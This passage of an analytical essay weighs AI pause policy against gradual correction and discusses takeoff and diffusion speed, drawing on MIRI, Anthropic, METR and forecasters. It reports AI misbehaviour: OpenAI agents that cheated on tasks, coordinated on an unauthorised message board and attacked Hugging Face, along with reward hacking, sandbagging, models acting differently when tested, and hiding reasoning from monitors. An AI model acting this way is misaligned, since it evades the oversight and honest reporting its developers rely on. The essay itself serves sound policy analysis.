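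None of this would be dangerous if the goals were right, so much depends on the claim that current training can't make them right. Training automatically adjusts a model until its outputs score well, without developers writing its goals. MIRI argues that this tends to produce rough substitutes for the intended aim. Its main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that stopped being a good guide to nutrition once junk food existed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, has a further weakness because it relies on people to rate a model's answers, and they cannot usefully rate plans they do not understand.

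The comparison with evolution is limited because natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers choose the training data, examine the result and try again. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than evolution, but argues that developers can still only train and test behaviour, and have no reliable way to put a particular goal in a model or confirm that it is there.

A separate premise is that developers will not catch failures in time. MIRI compares testing a weak system to watching someone play a board game, when they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. The real test comes only when the system could take over, and nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Developers might also accidentally hide the warning signs, since training a model to stop showing dangerous reasoning may only conceal that reasoning.

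This premise makes MIRI's case hard to weaken with evidence of good behaviour. Bad behaviour by a weak model counts as evidence of danger, but MIRI would expect good behaviour from both a safe model and a dangerous one that is waiting to act. The argument isn't circular, because MIRI says a theory connecting behaviour in training with behaviour in deployment could in principle provide reassurance. It thinks researchers are nowhere near having one.

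MIRI then argues that an alignment failure would be fatal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and people both use resources and could build a competing AI. MIRI pictures the AI as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. Slow experiments would hold it back, but MIRI expects it to find ways to run fewer. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

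The last premise concerns how long alignment will take. MIRI could "easily see" it taking several generations of researchers. MIRI also doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and those people would need the authority to reject every proposal if necessary. Someone could accept that current training produces the wrong goals and still reject this premise, or think that weaker systems will reveal the problem in time.

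### The case for correcting AI as it develops

Amodei is more hopeful. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which AI turns out well if everyone does their job. He complains that Amodei asserts the theory more than he argues for it. A full argument would need at least four premises.

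The most basic assumption is that AI improves in steps small enough for developers to learn a good deal about each model from the one before it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reasons this way when it cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think its current models have no severe hidden misalignment. It also lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. In November, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) describes this as an important crux between them, since future systems could far outnumber and outthink humans.

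Gradual correction also requires dangerous tendencies to appear before they can do irreversible harm. MIRI replies that a system with a real chance of taking over is in a new situation. But opportunities to escape control may grow gradually. A system that can break into one company is still far from able to overthrow a government, and we might expect a system that would seize a large opportunity to seize some small ones first, unless it can detect when waiting is more likely to succeed. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether models will become good at hiding before they can cause catastrophic harm. MIRI notes that the first models to deceive their evaluators did so clumsily, and fears that this leads observers to dismiss the behaviour. Someone who believes in gradual correction can reply that a clumsy attempt is a useful warning.

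Next, the repairs have to work, and keep working on stronger models. Christiano expects two things to help for the next few generations of models: better grading of AI work, and fixes for reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing what its developers intended). But according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. But if all three depended on people's ability to judge the AI's work, they could fail together, and the chance would be closer to 40%.

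Finally, companies must slow down when they do not have a fix. Some evidence suggests they will. The researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a model's behaviour, after a run of misalignment incidents. Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Slowing down is a real sacrifice for companies in a race, but a few months of slower training is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning superintelligence.

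### The evidence from 2026

The July breakout at OpenAI is evidence for both sides. According to Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), independent testing groups found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board over a week. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly cheated to complete tasks, and that this led to the breakout.

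The July incident seems to strengthen MIRI's claim that AI systems will work around whatever blocks their goals. It also gives some support to the gradual view, because the failure came from a fault developers already knew about and appeared while people could still recover. But the agents had about two weeks before OpenAI noticed, and a much more capable group could have done far more in that time. The incident can't show whether stronger agents would leave such obvious evidence.

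Training experiments give some direct evidence about whether fixes last. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of older versions of Claude, the company's model. They trained models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves behaved in fictional dilemmas. Misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

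This is good evidence against the strongest version of MIRI's claim, that training changes only surface behaviour in situations like those it covers. It also suggests that explaining the reasons for good conduct works better than training the conduct directly. But the direct training shows that a model can do better on a test without behaving better elsewhere. None of the models had a real opportunity to take over anything, and a result of about zero on one set of fictional dilemmas can't establish how a far stronger system would act when it had something to gain.

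Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update gives no failure rate because it reports the team's judgement about its field, not a controlled experiment. It deserves weight because Anthropic would benefit from a more optimistic view.

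Lindsey's statement is compatible with the experiment, since some training can carry over well even if much of it does not. If the method matters this much, researchers can probably still find better ones, so t is above zero for current models. Neither source shows that the improvements would continue up to superintelligence.

The most thorough public argument that current models are safe is probably the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is small, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also rates severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the current models were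 trained, and tests of the models themselves. From each line alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify a firmer conclusion only if they would not all miss the same problem.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker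 than the public evidence suggested.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The review's verdict is about p × (1 − q) for the models of mid-2026, and it implies little about superintelligence. If the risk is low because capability is limited, the verdict will stop holding as capability grows. Supporters of light-touch policy can correctly cite the review to show that there is no emergency yet, and supporters of a halt can correctly cite it to show that companies are working hard to remove the one thing that keeps people safe, which is the models' limited capability.

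Cotra doubts that anyone can measure the risk well. Researchers have no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has improved models or taught them to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test, so good results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. If tests cannot show whether a model is safe, what governments should do depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is partly a normative question.

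The evidence therefore leaves p for superintelligence very uncertain. It gives some support to the idea that failures appear early, but not that developers reliably notice them early. It also shows that researchers can improve alignment methods within months, at least for models that people can still supervise.

### Why greater difficulty does not simply favour a pause

A pause becomes more attractive as alignment gets harder, but only up to a point. The table below gives three invented views, assuming that a pause holds and that research continues at a steady rate during it.

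| Alignment is | p | q | Risk without a pause | Years of research to halve the risk | D for a 2-year pause | D for a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Moderately hard | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Extremely hard | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

With the earlier starting values, a 50% chance that the pause holds and a total cost of 0.04, a pause needs a D of at least 0.08 to be worthwhile. By that test, only the person who thinks alignment is moderately hard should support the two-year pause. The person who thinks it is easy sees little risk to remove. The most frightened person sees an enormous risk, but expects two years of research to remove less than a twentieth of it.

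That leaves a long halt or none. A thirty-year halt would cut the risk by 0.45, which could justify it despite very large downsides. But if it has only a one in ten chance of holding, the expected reduction falls to 0.045. That barely exceeds the downsides of the short pause, and those of a thirty-year halt would surely be much larger. Two people who agree that alignment is extremely hard can therefore disagree about policy, with one supporting a global ban and the other no restraint at all, because they disagree about whether governments can maintain a halt. Even after thirty years, the remaining risk in this example is 0.45. This may explain why MIRI wants a halt to last at least until there is a scientific consensus that building superintelligence would not destroy humanity, however long that takes.

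The steady rate is a simplification, because alignment might depend on one breakthrough. In that case, a short pause would probably achieve nothing, but it would be very valuable if the breakthrough came during it. The answers in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence also depend on how fast safety research progresses.

The less risk people will accept, the longer the pause they need. On the moderate view, cutting the risk from 30% to 15% takes three years, but cutting it to 1% takes about fifteen. Lifland's dispute with Amodei is partly about this. As Lifland reads him, Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small" without relying on international coordination. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably require an international deal.

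A short pause can still make sense to someone who thinks alignment is very hard, if it leads to a longer one. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. The immediate benefit would be a better chance of a long slowdown, and the table does not include that benefit. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

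Opinions of individual companies follow the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks good to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, while people who think the problems are much harder than that see a grim outlook whichever company is ahead.

### What a pause would be for

On 3 September 2026, Sanders quoted Patel's description of the July agents in calling for an immediate pause. Patel replied that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", as Tech Times reports. He accepted that a pause might be important at some point, but he asked "Pause to do what?" and wanted its supporters to explain clearly what it would be for.

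Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, to make sure that the systems that will start it are well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. He doubts that a global pause could last, and points out that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it, so development would resume with more hardware. He thinks a year of delay would be worth more later, when AI could do much of the research, than today, when the available researchers are mostly human.

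Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives one of several answers to Patel's question, and it is fairly direct. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a company that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and could resume training if nobody else joined in. The value of this answer depends on how useful the extra people would be. If MIRI is right that too few people can recognise a good solution, moving hundreds of capability researchers to alignment would help less than you would expect from their number.

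Christiano gives a different purpose for a pause. He wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and their research secrets. Otherwise, as he told Patel in November, someone might steal a very powerful system that a laboratory was trying to delay for safety reasons, and the laboratory would then have to stop waiting. So he would pause now partly to make a later pause possible. Someone could support this even if they thought human researchers would make almost no progress on alignment in the meantime, because improving security is a more familiar kind of problem.

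Whether a later pause would be possible is also in dispute. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that both pauses would be hard to achieve, but that the later one looks harder. He is responding to the two usual reasons for waiting, that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before human level and that human-level AI will help with safety research. If he is right, the greater value of Patel's later pause must be weighed against its lower chance of happening. A later pause that would remove twice as much risk as an earlier one, but is less than half as likely to happen, has a smaller expected benefit, even before counting the danger of developing AI to human level first.

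### Whether AI could do the alignment research

Patel's timing and many company plans rely on AI doing alignment research. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Many copies of a capable model could work day and night, so a few months might produce decades' worth of research.

That would greatly change the bottom row of the table. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, a two-year pause would yield twenty years' worth of research, and its D would rise from 0.04 to about 0.33. If a pause were certain to hold whenever it began, waiting for such AI would be worthwhile as long as the wait added less than about 0.29 to the probability of catastrophe. If the pause had a 50% chance of holding whenever it began, the limit would be about 0.15. If AI made no useful difference to alignment research, waiting would only add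 risk.

MIRI rejects the plan to use unaligned AI to align a superintelligence, calling it "unsound" because researchers would have to rely on systems whose reliability is in doubt. They would also need to recognise a correct answer, which MIRI thinks the field cannot do well even when the proposals come from people. Lifland is less absolute, but he calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" and does not think they put anyone within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

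Supporters of using AI for alignment research can answer that an AI doesn't need to be perfectly trustworthy to be useful. A model might build a monitoring tool, which people could check by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. Developers could also compare the work of several models or ask one to look for errors in another's. It's reasonable to hope that AI can help solve alignment if most of the research can be divided into parts that people can check. But success may depend on judging whether an entire approach would still work on a superintelligence, which nobody can test in advance.

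So far, AI's help has been easier to demonstrate in capabilities research, where researchers can test whether a new method raises a score. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks of this kind. AI might therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. The cheating that OpenAI reported in July is also a bad sign, because a model that has learned to satisfy a grader may produce alignment research that only looks convincing.

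A model could also hold back deliberately. Anthropic considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms slightly across many tasks so that no single failure stands out. In its report, Anthropic judges that safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. METR's doubts about the monitoring make that judgement hard to rely on for much stronger models.

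The plan to automate alignment research also needs a long enough period when AI is capable enough to help but people can still control it. If development passes through that stage in a few weeks, even honest and capable AI researchers may not finish the work. A pause at that stage would give them more time, so people who are optimistic about the plan have a reason to want the means of pausing ready before the stage begins.

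## How fast AI improves and spreads

How long AI would stay at that useful but controllable stage is a question about takeoff. People often confuse it with the question of how long the world has until AGI, or with the question of how fast AI capabilities spread from the laboratory into use across the economy and the state, which is called diffusion. Someone could consistently expect AGI next year, superintelligence two years later, and most offices to look much the same throughout.

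### What each speed means for policy

The time until AGI limits which institutions governments can build before it arrives. If AGI is a year away, they must rely on the powers and officials they already have, which favours blunt measures such as an emergency pause or a national project built from existing companies. If it is twenty years away, they can first set up a regulator, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty. They also have a reason to wait, because rules written now might not fit the technology that arrives.

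The faster takeoff happens, the less anyone can learn along the way. If a government needs 18 months to respond to an accident with an enforced rule, it could do so three times in a five-year takeoff but not even once in a one-year takeoff, when only rules made in advance would matter. A fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case for limits that take effect automatically, or for a halt before takeoff begins. It also makes a small lead more valuable, because a rival three months behind might face a far more capable system, and this leads some people who expect a fast takeoff to favour racing. A slow takeoff strengthens the case for testing and incident reporting, with rules that tighten as evidence comes in.

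Slow diffusion lets ordinary regulation keep up. A medical regulator can judge AI tools one at a time, and workers have time to change jobs. Fast diffusion strengthens the case for checks before release, because a flawed system could be in millions of workplaces before anyone finds the flaw. But slow diffusion isn't always safer, because hospitals and power companies may be slow to adopt new defences while attackers adopt new weapons at once.

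A fast takeoff combined with slow diffusion is difficult for regulators, because a dangerous system could exist inside a company while the economy shows little sign of it. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns against conflating these two speeds and suggests that many barriers to wider social effects would probably remain even with much better models.

### The research feedback loop

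The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much AI accelerates its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that wrote and edited whole files. AI development would become a closed loop if AI systems could build their successors without people.

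Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. More labour increases the total research effort, though a shortage of chips for experiments may limit the increase. More effort produces more capable AI, unless the remaining ideas are too hard to find.

In a simple model, a one-unit gain in capability leads, through the three stages, to a further gain of r units with no extra chips. If r is 0.5, the gains run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, fading out with a total that never exceeds 2. If r is 1.2, each gain is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. Suppose r is the product of the strengths of the three stages. With invented strengths of 1.5, 0.6 and 1, r is 0.9 and the gains fade. Raising the second strength to 0.8 makes r 1.2, so the gains grow. Two people who differ only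 modestly about how much research depends on chips can therefore expect very different takeoffs.

Several other things could weaken the loop. Some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so researchers could not find them without more hardware. AI might also need millions of examples of every job, which could take years to collect. Forethought published an investigation of such data shortages, but its author ended up sceptical that they would stop an intelligence explosion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

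The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck. In a note of September 2026, he argued that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. Even so, if AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their current speed, research would go ten times faster. Narayanan also worries about quality. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

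### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

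METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

Other ways of analysing the data gave speedups of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

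METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can see why METR thinks progress has sped up, but not why it credits AI with most of the speed-up, and that attribution is the evidence for a feedback loop. Anthropic also dropped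 a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The setting was hardly neutral, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The measure is also limited because Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

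Anthropic was more definite in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public August report described the speedup as significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

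### What a doubling implies

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's part.

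Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to this estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence, and the square root comes from a very simple model of research.

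Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reacted most strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly the result of crediting it with 80% of METR's measured gain (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

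They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Most of the methods use data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. One of their new forecasts uses the same model but includes only the runs that match METR's figure. If the model was wrong about the present, those runs may also be wrong about the future.

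Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more cautious conclusion. He now thinks AI will automate its own research sooner and that AI labour grows much faster with capability than he had believed. But he has barely changed his mind about how much chips will limit progress. A doubling without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless, but it doesn't test whether a shortage of chips would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential ones. Davidson thinks the loop "could still go either way".

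### Why laboratories can run ahead of the public

Anthropic's acceleration is easier to see when its internal models are considered alongside its released ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but that argument is much harder to sustain once the internal models are included.

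An AI company can use a new model internally as soon as the model is useful, without waiting for approval from a customer or a hospital's procurement committee. Its staff are unusually good at using AI, and it can devote far more computing power to a task than an ordinary customer would. If it delays a release for safety reasons, it widens the gap between the models its researchers use and those available to everyone else.

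Executive Order 14409 requests early access to models for at most 30 days, but a company could use a model for months to build its successor before that period began. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore want inspection and reporting to cover internal use, while people who think the danger begins with deployment can accept checks at release.

### Normal or abnormal technology

Two works published in April 2025 became shorthand for the dispute about speed. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the opposing view. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is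 like a separate species.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, trace the path from a new method to a product, then to early adoption, then to the changes people make around it, with delays at each step. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor later stated their central claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape the effects. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

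Their evidence for slow diffusion comes mostly from work where mistakes can cause serious harm. They examined about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. Even when many people adopt a technology quickly, they may use it only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

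The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most careful institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, even though hospitals may not have a good sepsis tool. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A chatbot is general enough that people can start using it without buying a system or asking permission.

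These figures show that people try AI quickly, but not that they hand decisions over to it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. The reply's better argument is that *AI 2027* requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI, not most of the economy. For the takeoff itself, adoption by the companies alone might be enough, since years of delay in hospitals would not slow research at Anthropic.

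The reply points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. The slow progress of self-driving cars may therefore reflect how much data AI needs, and that amount could fall. This answers the claim that there is a fixed limit on learning, but not the claim that societies will restrict risky experiments. A drug trial also takes time to show whether patients live longer, no matter how clever its designer is.

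The two camps agree that progress will be continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, and the AI Futures Project answers that a mountain face can be continuous and still too steep to ski down. They disagree about how fast progress will become and whether it will carry over into the outside world, so looking for a sudden break in the data will not settle their dispute.

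### How the forecasts have fared

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they predict, AI will remain a normal technology and won't be able to work alone for long periods. Automating parts of AI research will speed it up, "but not dramatically so", because other parts will hold it back.

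Both predictions are now out of date. METR's doubling meets the standard for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met that standard, but it based this on what it expected from future models. The OpenAI agents behind the July breakout had spent a week exchanging messages on their own.

The article also said that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI has already done so in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a proof, found by an internal model, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported.

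The article's forecast that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate looks right. One of its examples was Humanity's Last Exam, a test with expert-level questions in many subjects. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% in November 2026. But as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, a high score may mean less than it seems to. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI no longer considered the programming test SWE-bench Verified useful, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

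*AI 2027* has so far predicted the pace of research better than its critics have, and some developments came earlier than it predicted. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario. The American military also signed large contracts with AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. The scenario's main event, an intelligence explosion, has not happened. When the scenario came out, its co-authors Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By the time of the joint article, these had moved back to 2030, 2035 and 2033, but in November 2026 the three shortened their timelines again.

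Other specialists' forecasts were also too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a model had already reached about 12 hours by early March, up from five, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

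*AI as Normal Technology* has done better on what happens outside the laboratory. Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. But Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. This spending shows that customers find AI useful, but not how many jobs AI can do on its own.

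### One person's uncertainty

Anyone who tries to choose a policy by choosing a speed will find it hard to settle on one. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gave his probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* in 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long various later events would take:

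| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
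| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The third row is closest to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Alexander gives a one-in-four chance that it follows AGI within two years, which might not be long enough to negotiate a treaty. He gives the same chance that it takes more than fifty years, by which time most of today's officials would no longer be in office.

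He argues that recursive self-improvement could make the gap very short. But it could also be long, because inventors usually need wide experience with one generation of technology before they can build the next, so slow diffusion might slow invention too, however clever the AI is. Alexander answers that people now discover more in a year than they did in a century of the distant past, so invention can speed up enormously.

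His range is also a snapshot. He said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have since moved earlier.

### Where agreement on policy ends

The joint article endorses several policies, although its two sides disagree about almost everything after the next few years. Both want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow the industry. They agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that nobody should rely on alignment as the only defence. They think spreading AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen.

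People who disagree about takeoff speed can still agree on these policies, because the policies are useful at either speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that auditing has a value of 1 if takeoff is slow and 10 if it is fast. Everyone should then support auditing, whatever chance they give to a fast takeoff. Suppose also that a pause has a value of −20 if takeoff is slow, because it delays benefits for little gain in safety, and 50 if takeoff is fast. Only someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff above 20/70, or about 29%, should support the pause. A person who puts that chance at 10% and a person who puts it at 60% can therefore campaign together for audits but will disagree about the pause.

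On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the industry first and then by international agreement. The same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study AI's bottlenecks and help institutions adapt. They still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities would, and they wanted resilience to become central to managing the risks.

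The camps are closer on recursive self-improvement than this suggests. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework held unless or until there was a discontinuity. By September he was calling fully closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than compute or superintelligence. He thinks people need to stay involved at enough points to understand and direct the process, and that full automation could end that involvement. Lifland and colleagues also want to prevent a company from handing its research to an AI it cannot trust.

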